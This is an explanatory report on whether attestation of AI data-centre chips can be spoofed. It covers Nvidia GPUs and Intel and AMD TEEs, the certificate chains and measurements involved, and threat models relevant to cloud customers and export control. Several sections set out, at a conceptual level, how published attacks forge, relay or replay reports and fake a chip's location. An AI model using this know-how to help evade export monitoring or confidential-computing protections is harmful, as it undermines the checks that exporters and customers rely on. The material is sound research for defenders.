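# Whether AI Chip Attestation Can Be Spoofed, and How It Is Independently Checked

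## What attestation is and what counts as spoofing it

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software or firmware it runs. Firmware is the low-level code that starts and controls a chip. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train and run AI models, can produce such statements, and so can server processors from Intel and AMD. The verifier, which is the party or service that checks a statement, may check whether a real chip has answered, whether that chip is in the expected state, and whether it is in the expected place. Spoofing attestation means making a verifier accept a false statement about any of these.

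An attestation report covers only a chip's identity and state. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the attestation process of Nvidia's H100 GPU and finds that the report consists of 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Neither part records where the chip is. Anyone checking the chip's location has to infer it from evidence outside the report, such as the network address a response came from or the time it took to arrive.

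Two kinds of user rely on these reports, and they distrust different people. The first is a cloud customer who distrusts the server's operator, such as a hospital that sends patient records to a rented machine or a company that loads a model it does not want copied. These customers have no control over the hardware, while the operator's administrators have a great deal. Customers can work inside a confidential virtual machine, which runs entirely in a processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. The customers release their data or decryption keys only after the hardware passes attestation.

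An exporter or a government distrusts the chip's owner, who may have moved it somewhere the export licence does not allow. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors. It also reports that Nvidia has announced it will make some cloud providers outside the US use its tracking technology. In November 2026 the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill but was not yet law, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

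The exporter also has to know that the attestation comes from the particular H100 it sold to a particular buyer, whereas a cloud customer may only need to know that some genuine H100 is doing the work.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a small change gives a quite different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The hash of a firmware or configuration component is called a measurement. The manufacturer publishes a signed list of correct measurements, called reference values, and the verifier compares the chip's measurements with them.

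A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key is kept secret and produces signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them. A valid signature shows which key signed a text and that the text has not changed since, but not that the text is true. Sokolov (2026) makes the same distinction in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*: the signature identifies the key that signed a record but does not establish what state the machine was in when the record was signed.

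A verifier that has never dealt with a chip cannot tell from a public key alone who holds it, so it relies on a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a given holder. Certificates form chains. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the device identity key, a secret that it fuses into one chip at manufacture, and the device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the reports. (Nvidia's chain has further links.) The verifier, which already has a copy of the manufacturer's topmost certificate, follows the chain up to it and checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate along the way, for instance because a key leaked. The chain stops at the root of trust, which is the hardware and first code that everything else relies on and that nothing else checks.

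The last component is the nonce, a new random number that the verifier sends with each request. The chip must include it in the signed report, so that an old report cannot be reused to answer a new request.

### One challenge and one response

This example of the exchange uses numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose the correct firmware has the measurement 22. Chip 0417's attestation key has the private part 7 and the public part (3, 33), and a certificate from the manufacturer ties the public part to the chip.

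1. The verifier picks the nonce 58 and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip, which measured its firmware when it started and got 22, writes a report: nonce 58, measurement 22.
3. It hashes the report. The toy hash here adds the two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 33, so 80 becomes 14.
4. It signs the hash by raising 14 to the power 7, its private key, and again keeping the remainder after division by 33. The signature is 20.
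5. The verifier receives the report, the signature and the certificate. It checks the certificate, hashes the report for itself and gets 14, then raises the signature to the power 3: 20³ is 8,000, which leaves a remainder of 14. The two agree, so the key of chip 0417 signed this report.
6. The nonce in the report is the one the verifier sent, and 22 is on the list of reference values. The verifier accepts.

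If the operator loads altered firmware whose measurement is 27, the chip hashes 58 and 27 to 19 and produces the signature 13. The signature is valid, but the verifier rejects the report because 27 is not on the list. If the operator changes the 27 to 22 in transit, the report hashes to 14, but checking the signature 13 still gives 19, so the verifier rejects that report too.

The numbers in this example are too small to be secure. Anyone can see that 33 is 3 times 11 and work out the private key, and many different reports share a hash. Real schemes use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the key or find two reports with the same hash.

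*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) description of how remote attestation works, notes that a matching nonce shows only that the device signed after the verifier generated the nonce. The measurements it signed may be much older. For example, a chip that measures its firmware at start-up and runs for a month will sign month-old measurements with a new nonce. Timestamps are an alternative, but they need a clock that the verifier can trust, and in many TEEs the only clock lies outside the protected area.

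### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties in such an exchange. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to release a decryption key or report a chip as missing. The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the manufacturer, which vouches that the device can protect its keys and measure itself properly. It also relies on a provider of reference values, which is usually the manufacturer too.

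Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "passport" arrangement, the attester sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents it to the relying party. In the "background-check" arrangement, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

One organisation can also hold several roles. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes GPU attestation in which the relying party sits inside the customer's confidential virtual machine and sends the nonce to the GPU from there. The customer can then do the comparison with the reference values locally or leave it to Nvidia, whose *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview* describes both a local verifier and a remote service that returns a signed result. A customer who uses the remote service depends on Nvidia as endorser,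 source of the reference values and verifier.

In export control, the attester is the difficult role because the party under suspicion has the chip and can keep it indefinitely. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many uses a device's owner must not be able to extract its keys, and that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible.

### Five ways to mislead a verifier

**Someone with a stolen key can forge a report.** In the toy exchange, anyone who learns the number 7 can write "measurement 22" under any nonce without a chip. The forger fills in every field, so the report falsifies both identity and state. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this to Intel's server processors in *TEE.fail*. They used a memory-tapping device that cost under $1,000 to build to recover an Intel-certified signing key from a machine in fully trusted status. They could then sign reports for code that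 ran with no hardware protection. The key was Intel's, not one from inside an Nvidia GPU.

In a **relay**, the attacker passes the verifier's nonce to a second, uncompromised chip and returns that chip's report. Every check in the toy exchange succeeds, including the nonce check, because a real chip with correct firmware has just signed the report. But the report describes the second chip, so the verifier still doesn't know the state of the chip that will do the work. Chuang and colleagues also did this with Nvidia's attestation, presenting a report from a different computer as their own.

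In such a case, the verifier lacks binding, a cryptographic link between a report and one machine, session or place. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client applications, describes the failure in general terms: a verifier that checks only the evidence's authenticity and measurements may accept a malicious application based on another machine's report. A certificate helps only if the verifier knows which chip it should be talking to and can tie the session to that chip.

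In a **replay attack**, the attacker sends an old report from the right device, which misrepresents the device's current state. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a machine produces evidence before someone corrupts it and the attacker resends that evidence afterwards. The nonce prevents this only if the verifier checks that the nonce it got back matches the one it sent.

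Project Veraison is an open-source reference implementation of the IETF's verifier role, with separate modules for different kinds of hardware. Sokolov found that its two modules for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs a computer's measurements, checked a report's signature and measurements but not its nonce. The software copied the session's nonce into its result, which made it look as though the report's nonce had been checked. An attacker who had captured one good report could therefore reuse it to pass verification at any later time, until the key or the reference values changed.

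Sokolov added the nonce comparison to one of the modules and submitted the same report twice, unchanged. The verifier accepted it in the session it was made for and rejected it in a new one. He used a software emulation of a TPM, which matters little because the omission was in the verifier. He established the fault in the other module by reading its code. Three modules for other hardware compared the nonce. He reported the problem in June 2026. A contributor's change in July made the nonce available for checking and added tests for replay, but did not add the rule that compares it.

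**A chip can report altered firmware as sound.** Suppose chip 0417 runs firmware with measurement 27, but its own key signs a fresh report giving 22, the value for sound firmware. The report identifies the right chip and is false only about its state. This can happen only if the code that takes the measurement is corrupt or the firmware changes after it is measured. Chips usually start in stages, with each stage measuring the next before handing over control, so a corrupt early stage can misreport everything that follows. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) describes a comparable result on AMD server hardware, where an attack on the memory bus produced falsified attestation for confidential virtual machines. That case involved altered code on a host processor, not altered GPU firmware.

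**A verifier can infer a false location from a true report.** Suppose an exporter asks chip 0417 for a report. The reply gives the chip's identity and state correctly, and it comes from an internet address in the country named on the licence. The exporter concludes that the chip is there, but the chip is in another country, and a small server at that address is forwarding traffic to and from it.

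Cloud customers also have reason to care where the hardware is, because someone with physical access can attempt attacks that a remote intruder cannot. Chuang and colleagues write that after TEE.fail was disclosed, several services that depend on TEEs adopted checks that the hardware is in a secure data centre.

A borrowed report can also be used to fake a location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers an operator who runs a confidential virtual machine on local hardware but forwards all TPM queries to a machine at a cloud provider, so that the customer believes the work is happening at the provider's site. A crude attempt is detectable because the measurements from the two machines do not match. Binding the virtual machine more tightly to the TPM would stop a careful attempt, but it would not stop the forwarding server in the exporter's case, where the report already comes from the right chip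 and never contained a location.

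## How an Nvidia data-centre GPU proves its identity and state

Nvidia has published overviews of GPU attestation but no full specification, and most of the firmware involved is secret. The most detailed outside account comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They assigned an H100 to a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD processors, modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, and intercepted the certificates and reports that passed through it. They could see what entered and left the GPU but not the code inside it, so they inferred some internal steps from Nvidia's patents and the driver's source code.

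### The fused key and the boot sequence

The chain of proof begins with the device identity key, which nobody can change once Nvidia has fused it into the chip. The verifier has to trust Nvidia's factory, because no later check can distinguish a chip's own signature from one made with a leaked copy of its key.

The GPU also has to start with sound firmware every time someone switches it on. It contains several small processors that start before the part that does the calculations, and each checks firmware for the next. An Nvidia engineer gave the order in a 2024 thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, and Gu and colleagues traced the middle steps in the driver:

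1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip made by Microchip starts first. It checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
2. The FSP starts from read-only code on the GPU itself, which checks the same firmware again.
3. The driver puts firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, into ordinary memory and sends the FSP its address, hash and signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts a small first program.
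4. That program loads the GSP's main firmware, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, a processor for security tasks such as decrypting incoming data.

The root of trust is the FSP's read-only code and, if present, the Microchip chip. The verifier does not have to trust the server's operator in step 3, because if the operator altered the GSP's firmware in ordinary memory, the firmware would fail the FSP's check.

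The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes steps 3 and 4 the same way, for both Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell. In the generation before Hopper, the driver had to coordinate several loading stages across SEC2 and the GSP.

Public sources differ on which processor produces the report. In Nvidia's patents it is SEC2, and Gu and colleagues conclude that only SEC2 can read the fused key. A talk at Nvidia's 2023 developer conference named the FSP instead, and the engineer in the forum thread wrote that a part of the GSP signs the report. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between SEC2 and the FSP unimportant for security, since the customer has to trust both anyway. That holds for a verifier, which sees only the signature, but someone reviewing the firmware for ways to leak the key would need to know which processor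 to examine.

The signature checks at start-up block firmware that Nvidia did not sign, but an outsider does not see their result. The checks also do not by themselves rule out an older version with a known flaw, because Nvidia signed that version too. The verifier therefore needs a report of which firmware the GPU loaded.

### The attestation key and its certificates

The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, not its device identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, it derives the attestation key by combining its fused secret with the measurements of certain firmware components. If one of those components changes, the chip derives a different attestation key. Changes to other components don't affect the key and appear only in the report's measurements, as in the toy exchange with chip 0417.

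The attestation key's certificate includes a firmware identifier. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the contents of a verification result, the verifier checks that this identifier matches the one in the report. A stolen attestation key should therefore work only for reports that name that firmware. A thief with the fused secret, however, could in principle derive a key for any firmware.

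Nvidia's chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the lowest two, which are for the attestation key and the device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which are for the provisioning authority that signs the device identity certificate, the GPU model, and Nvidia's self-signed root. The verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy, because a corrupt driver could otherwise supply an entire false chain with a false root. At this step the verifier trusts Nvidia's certificate authorities and whoever installed its copy of the root certificate.

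The verifier then checks the certificates' status with Nvidia's revocation service. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists the possible statuses as good, revoked or unknown. The request can include its own nonce.

Revocation matters because the chips' certificates practically never expire. Intel's *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority* (2026) gives a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs in which the certificate chain for the GPUs' reports is valid until 31 December 9999, while the certificates behind the reference values expire in 2027. If somebody extracts a chip's key, the chip's certificates will remain valid until Nvidia learns of the theft and revokes them. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who find a revoked certificate in a GPU's chain to stop using the device and get a replacement.

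### The 64 records and the reference values

Once the certificates pass, the verifier requests the report. The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that components use to authenticate each other and report measurements. Each of the report's 64 records contains the measurement's type, its size, and the hash itself. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce before checking the hashes.

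Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver, which runs on the host processor, even though Nvidia publishes reference values labelled "driver". In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports compiling and loading a modified driver and finding that attestation still passed. The reply explained that the GPU measures its fuses, its VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

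This omission matters because the driver negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPU. A corrupt driver could leak those keys while the GPU still produced valid reports. The customer has to check the driver through the processor's attestation, which measures the virtual machine that contains it.

To check the hashes, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and fetches a file of reference values for each, called a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM). An IETF wiki page on Nvidia's RIM service shows how anyone can request a list of the available files, sorted by product and version. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier again completes with its own copy of the root certificate. The verifier also checks that no record has a value in both files. It then compares each record in the report with the reference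 values, and a single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The verifier relies on Nvidia to decide what counts as correct in this comparison. The user in the forum thread also asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply gave no method. Because the firmware is closed, outsiders can confirm that a GPU runs what Nvidia released but can do little to judge whether the release is sound.

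If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to its ready state. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. This protects a customer who has chosen confidential mode, but it does not restrict an owner who wants to avoid attestation, because someone has to switch on confidential mode first.

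### Which steps need Nvidia's servers

A verifier can check the signature, the nonce and the certificate chain using only its own software and its copy of the root certificate. It gets the revocation status and the reference values from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a setup in which the customer's machine does all the comparing, but even there the software contacts Nvidia for both.

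For sites with no internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises under an agreement with Nvidia. Reference values for a given firmware version can be stored for a long time without much harm, but revocation data goes out of date, and a disconnected site will keep accepting a revoked chip until someone updates it.

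An exporter might prefer a verifier that does not depend on the manufacturer whose sales it is checking. The current design lets another party run the software and compare the GPU's measurements with the reference values, but that party would still need those values, the certificates and the revocation data from Nvidia.

### What a valid report leaves open

Nvidia describes attestation as proof that GPU hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. The current version of its list of claims has 31 entries for each GPU. Most record whether a check passed. Others give the hardware model, the firmware versions, a unique identifier for the chip, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. None gives the GPU's owner or workload, or its location, which is also missing from the attestation report.

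The unique identifier lets an exporter tell one H100 from another, but it doesn't show who owns the chip. Only the exporter's sales records connect the identifier to a buyer, and the report will look the same after that buyer resells the chip.

The GPU measures its firmware, not the programs that customers run on it, so a chip training a large model can give the same measurements as an idle one. A cloud customer can learn more from the CPU's attestation, which can cover the software in the virtual machine. An exporter can't get this information unless the chip's owner agrees to run measured software.

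If a machine relayed a report from another machine's GPU, the report would pass all these checks unless something tied it to the machine that delivered it, such as the encrypted session between the driver and the GPU. Version 3 of the claims includes an optional list of the GPU's connections to the switches that join it to other GPUs. This list might help show which GPUs sit together, but it does not identify the host.

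### When a sound GPU fails

Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory* describes a case in which GPUs failed attestation although nobody had tampered with them. Some Hopper GPUs develop a fault in one of their memory channels. Nvidia's diagnostics can permanently turn off the faulty channel by programming fuses on the chip, so the customer doesn't have to return the GPU. The GPU works normally afterwards, but the repair changes its measurements.

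Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the new measurements as legitimate. The advisory lists five affected versions in the 550 series. A repaired GPU running one of them could fail attestation with a message about mismatched measurements, which a customer would also expect to see if someone had altered the firmware. Nvidia says this is not a security vulnerability and recommends a newer driver.

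Nvidia suggests that customers who have not yet upgraded show the advisory to their security team to confirm that the failure comes from a known hardware change. The advisory can make that explanation plausible, but it cannot show that a particular GPU had the repair. The customer would have to install the newer driver and run attestation again to see whether the mismatch goes away.

Attestation can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* mentions unsupported driver and VBIOS versions, missing or malformed reference values, and expired certificates. An exporter who took every failed report as evidence of tampering would accuse some owners who had only repaired a GPU or missed an update.

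### Attesting the processor and the GPU together

A GPU alone cannot protect a customer's work, because the data and the driver are on the host processor before anything reaches the GPU. Intel therefore recommends composite attestation, in which one request covers both the processor and the GPU. Intel's client software collects a report from the processor's TEE and another from the GPU, and sends them to its verification service, Trust Authority. The service checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia, which returns a signed verdict. The service then checks Nvidia's signature and includes the verdict in its own signed result. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

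The customer now relies on two manufacturers, each for its own chip. If Nvidia's service is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no result at all, and the nonce may expire while the customer waits. Intel can also run Nvidia's verifier itself instead of sending each report to Nvidia, but it still depends on Nvidia for reference values and revocation data.

A composite result puts the verdicts on the processor and the GPU in one signed document, but this does not prove that the two chips are in the same server. Intel describes the two pieces of evidence as independent and says the GPU can be in a remote server as long as its driver runs there too. The customer needs a separate reason to believe that the attested processor is using the attested GPU.

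### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

In Intel's sample result, Blackwell GPUs go through the same checks as Hopper GPUs: certificates, revocation, nonce, signature and reference values. The larger changes are in the chip's connections. When a confidential virtual machine uses eight Hopper GPUs, they send data to each other unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Blackwell encrypts these connections.

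On Hopper, the GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypts data and leaves it in a shared area for the GPU to collect. Blackwell's hardware supports a direct encrypted connection, if the processor does too. Gu and colleagues explain that a trusted component on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision. The GPU can access the machine's private memory only after the virtual machine approves it. This would give the processor and the GPU an authenticated link, which a report carried by the driver does not provide.

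The software for this was still incomplete in early 2026. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's driver release 590 used the shared area for both generations. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for the encrypted connection and device authentication, with more planned for later releases.

With Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell that Nvidia announced in January 2026, a customer has to check the whole rack. According to Nvidia, one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and its confidential computing covers the entire rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among these chips. The switches and network cards need attestation too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes SPDM attestation for the company's newest NVLink switch and several of its network cards.

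A verifier could therefore receive well over a hundred genuine reports and still have to establish that they all come from the same rack. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, the Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components into one trusted system, to prevent relay and substitution, among the challenges the company had met. They said manufacturers and their partners had yet to fix inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

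## Threat models: who might cheat and what they can reach

Whether an attacker can exploit a weak link between two components depends on what they can access. A threat model states the attacker's access and goal, and lists the attacks the designers chose not to defend against, which are called "out of scope". A scheme can fully meet its threat model and still fail against an attacker the designers left out.

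### Five attackers

A remote attacker has only a network connection. They can intercept traffic, look for flaws in internet-facing software, and rent a cloud machine and pass off its genuine reports as another machine's. They usually want a customer's data or decryption keys. They can also interfere with a location check without touching the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses landmark servers, which sit at known locations and time a chip's replies to set an upper limit on its distance. An attacker who broke into one of these servers and altered its clock could make it report false times.

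An administrator who controls all of a machine's software might cheat without opening the machine. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for the H100, this person may control the start-up firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. They may also install different firmware on the GPU or move the GPU between virtual machines. Servers also have a small management processor that gives technicians remote access to almost everything in the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block this processor's access to customers' data and let it read only basic information about the card's health.

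An owner with the machine on a bench can do all of this and can also attach instruments to the wiring between chips, unsupervised and with no time limit. In confidential mode, a device recording traffic between the processor and the GPU would capture only encrypted data. The connection between the processor and its memory is more exposed. Chuang and colleagues took their Intel key from that connection with an interposer, a small board inserted between the two to observe or alter the traffic.

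A laboratory able to open the chip package can try to read secrets from the silicon, including the GPU's device identity key. It might also reach the GPU's memory, which is in the same package and holds the customer's data unencrypted while the GPU works on it. Gu and colleagues leave this attacker out of scope because, they explain, modern GPUs have dense wiring and several protective layers, so an attempt would be difficult and would probably ruin the chip.

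The risk of ruining a chip while extracting its key matters more to some attackers than to others. A smuggler wants to run the chip in one country while using a copy of its key to answer the exporter from another, so the chip must still work after the extraction. Someone who only wants to convince a cloud customer that a genuine GPU is doing the work could use the key from a chip that no longer works.

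An insider at the manufacturer or in the supply chain may be able to forge attestation reports without access to the machine. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021, explains that Intel keeps, for each server processor, a copy of the root key fused into it. Intel uses that copy to derive the key that vouches for the processor's attestation keys. An employee who could misuse the copy could forge reports for a processor they had never seen. An exporter would want to know whether Nvidia keeps similar copies of its GPUs' keys.

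A government might also demand such keys from a manufacturer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, raises this possibility for Intel and AMD but calls it speculative.

Other insiders could alter hardware on its way to the buyer. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect any meaningful modification during shipping. These methods help against a dishonest carrier or warehouse but would not stop a manufacturer's employee who could get the altered product properly signed.

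### What AMD, Intel and Nvidia leave out of scope

SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. In its white paper on the design, AMD (2020) assumes that the hypervisor, start-up firmware, device drivers and other virtual machines are all malicious and may be working together. For two earlier versions of the technology, AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have flaws but that its operator meant well.

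AMD claims less protection against physical attacks. SEV-SNP can block a "cold boot" attack, in which someone analyses the memory chips offline. AMD left attacks on the memory connection of a running virtual machine out of scope because it thought they were very complex and needed a lot of local access and resources. The cheap interposer that Chuang and colleagues built undermines that reasoning.

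AMD's white paper gives the example of attackers who change the contents of memory, whereas Chuang and colleagues read encrypted traffic and worked out secrets from it. In its response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD treated physical attacks in general as out of scope and planned no mitigation.

AMD sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. Chuang and colleagues say Intel cannot issue a similar update for the weakness in its memory encryption, because it cannot change that part of the processor after manufacture.

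Intel makes similar trust assumptions for TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines. Its TDX white paper lists the platform's administrator, the hypervisor and the start-up firmware as untrusted. The customer has to trust the processor, Intel's TDX software and the protected program that signs reports.

SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program from the rest of the machine, became weaker against physical attacks when Intel moved it from personal computers to large servers. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original version was designed to stop someone with hardware access from reading protected memory, altering it or replacing it with an old copy. The server version does not stop that person from altering or replacing it, and it prevents reading only if they see the encrypted data once and cannot watch it change. Intel accepted weaker protection to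 gain speed and capacity, because the original design needed extra memory accesses to check for tampering, and these slowed it more as the protected area grew.

Intel therefore had a published basis for its response when two teams used interposers against SGX in 2025. It said that the attacks were outside the protection it offered and that it did not plan to list them in the public vulnerability register. It added that anyone relying on a platform should understand how well it is physically protected.

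Nvidia's list is shorter. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software attacks, "basic physical attacks", attacks on the cryptography and attempts to restore old software or data, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". They don't define the boundary between basic and sophisticated, but their goal for basic attacks is that interposers on the connection to the GPU or on the host's memory should not be able to leak data or code. However, Nvidia depends on encryption from Intel or AMD to protect the host's memory, and neither company promises to withstand an interposer there. A customer who read only Nvidia's white paper could expect more protection than the whole server provides.

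Some software attacks are also out of scope. A side-channel attack infers secrets from indirect evidence, such as which parts of memory a program uses, and an administrator can attempt one without opening the server. AMD expects programmers to defend against these attacks. It repeated this in *TDXRay*, its response to researchers who had traced memory use in Intel's confidential virtual machines.

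All three companies also exclude denial of service, since whoever runs a machine can always switch it off. A cloud customer whose machine stops responding loses time but can switch providers. The problem is bigger for an exporter, because an owner who has moved a chip could stop answering attestation requests. The exporter therefore needs a rule for chips that do not reply.

A chip can still be vulnerable to an attack that its threat model covers. AMD's threat model treats the host's start-up firmware as untrusted, so it counts as a defect if malicious firmware can defeat the chip's protections. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that such firmware could skip two steps meant to lock the chip's internal memory routing, as part of an attack that could forge attestation reports.

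### From the data centre to a hostile owner

The case against relying on these designs for export monitoring has four premises:

1. The vendors do not promise to protect secrets from someone who can attack the running server's memory connection or open the chip.
2. In a well-run data centre, guards, locks and the operator's own interests keep such people away.
3. In export monitoring, the suspect may be the owner, who controls the building and employs the guards.
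4. An attestation report does not reveal who has the machine.

A scheme that is sound in the data centre can therefore fail when a hostile owner holds the chip, and the verifier could not tell from the report which situation applied.

The first premise comes from the vendors' own documents. For the second, the Ritual essay says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric access control and round-the-clock surveillance. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that a cloud company has no business reason to steal from its customers when one whistleblower could destroy the business. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company set up to smuggle chips, because it has no such customers to lose.

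The third premise is true of some buyers and not others. It applies most clearly to a little-known reseller. A large cloud provider that buys GPUs under an export licence has much the same reasons to act honestly as it has when dealing with its customers. The exporter may not know in advance which kind of buyer it has, and a chip can change hands later.

The fourth is also a problem for cloud customers. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that customers depend on a trusted provider for physical security, but attestation does not identify the provider. The Ritual essay gives an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so someone could run the same firmware at home on an Intel processor and produce a report that appears to come from Google's data centre.

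Some blockchain networks have already had to deal with hostile owners, because they let anyone join with their own server if it passed attestation. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had further controls on who could join or added them. Chuang and colleagues describe some networks that check for a secure data centre and are also moving to accept only processors known to be in one. An exporter can't simply copy these controls, because it is still trying to establish where the chip is. It could send inspectors, but then the evidence would come from the visit rather than from attestation.

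The H100's identity key is inside the GPU, where an interposer on the host's memory cannot reach it. To copy that key, an owner would need a flaw in the GPU's firmware, a laboratory or help from an insider. The argument therefore does not show that a hostile owner can already forge an H100's report.

An exporter can limit the use of a stolen key by checking each chip against its sales records. Someone with the key could then deceive the exporter only about the chip it came from, whereas one key may be enough to repeatedly deceive a cloud customer who accepts any genuine chip. Someone hiding a thousand GPUs from the exporter this way would need a thousand keys, unless they found a weakness that all the chips shared.

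### The vendors' reply

The vendors can answer that they never promised to resist unlimited physical access, and that no general-purpose chip does. In its announcement about the attack by Chuang and colleagues, Intel left the scope of its threat model unchanged and included its standard notice that no product can be absolutely secure. On this view, the fault lies with whoever deployed the hardware where its documented assumptions did not hold.

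Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects this defence because secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. The criticism has some force, since Nertney and Mandakolathur themselves describe confidential computing as protecting users' data from a system's owners and operators, and many readers would take that to include an owner who tampers with the hardware. But Intel had published the limits of its server design four years before the attacks, and AMD had published its own a year before Intel.

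Who is right matters little to an exporter, because both sides agree that the protection does not hold against a determined owner. O'Gara and colleagues write that challenge-response location checks need chips with private keys that owners cannot read, and that hardware used to enforce AI rules may have to resist tampering by states. Intel, AMD and Nvidia do not claim that level of protection in their threat models.

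The table shows what each attacker could falsify in principle, whether or not anyone has done it. An owner can also do everything an administrator can, and a laboratory can do everything an owner can.

| Attacker | Identity | State | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker | Relay a rented chip's report, if nothing binds the report to the right machine | Replay an old report, if the verifier does not check the nonce | Corrupt the landmark servers' clocks |
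| Administrator with full software control | Relay a report from another machine they run | Relay a sound machine's report, or exploit a firmware flaw to forge one | Send the chip's replies through a server in the permitted country |
| Owner with the machine on a bench | Forge the host processor's identity with a key taken from memory traffic | Forge the host processor's report with the same key | Move the chip and forward its replies from the old site |
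| Laboratory able to open the chip package | Impersonate a GPU with its extracted key | Sign any measurements in that GPU's name | Answer from the permitted site with a copy of the key while the chip works elsewhere |
| Insider in the manufacturer or supply chain | Copy a chip's keys, or certify a chip that does not exist | Sign harmful firmware and list its measurements as correct | Give someone at the permitted site a copy of a chip's key |

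## Forged reports from attacks on the host processor

When a customer rents an H100 in confidential mode, the GPU's report covers neither the virtual machine that holds the data nor the driver inside it. The customer has to rely on the host processor's report for both.

An operator who can forge the processor's report can therefore deceive the customer without tampering with the GPU. Suppose the operator attaches a genuine H100 to an unprotected virtual machine and alters the driver to accept this. The GPU's firmware is sound and its report is true, but the operator adds a forged processor report that describes a protected virtual machine. Both reports appear valid, so the customer sends the data, which the operator can read in the virtual machine's unprotected memory.

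### How equal data gives away a signing key

Intel and AMD server processors encrypt a protected program's data before writing it to memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending TEEs against physical attacks, explains that the encryption depends on the data's physical address, so the same data looks different at two addresses. But the encryption is deterministic, meaning that writing the same data to the same address again produces the same encrypted result unless the key has changed.

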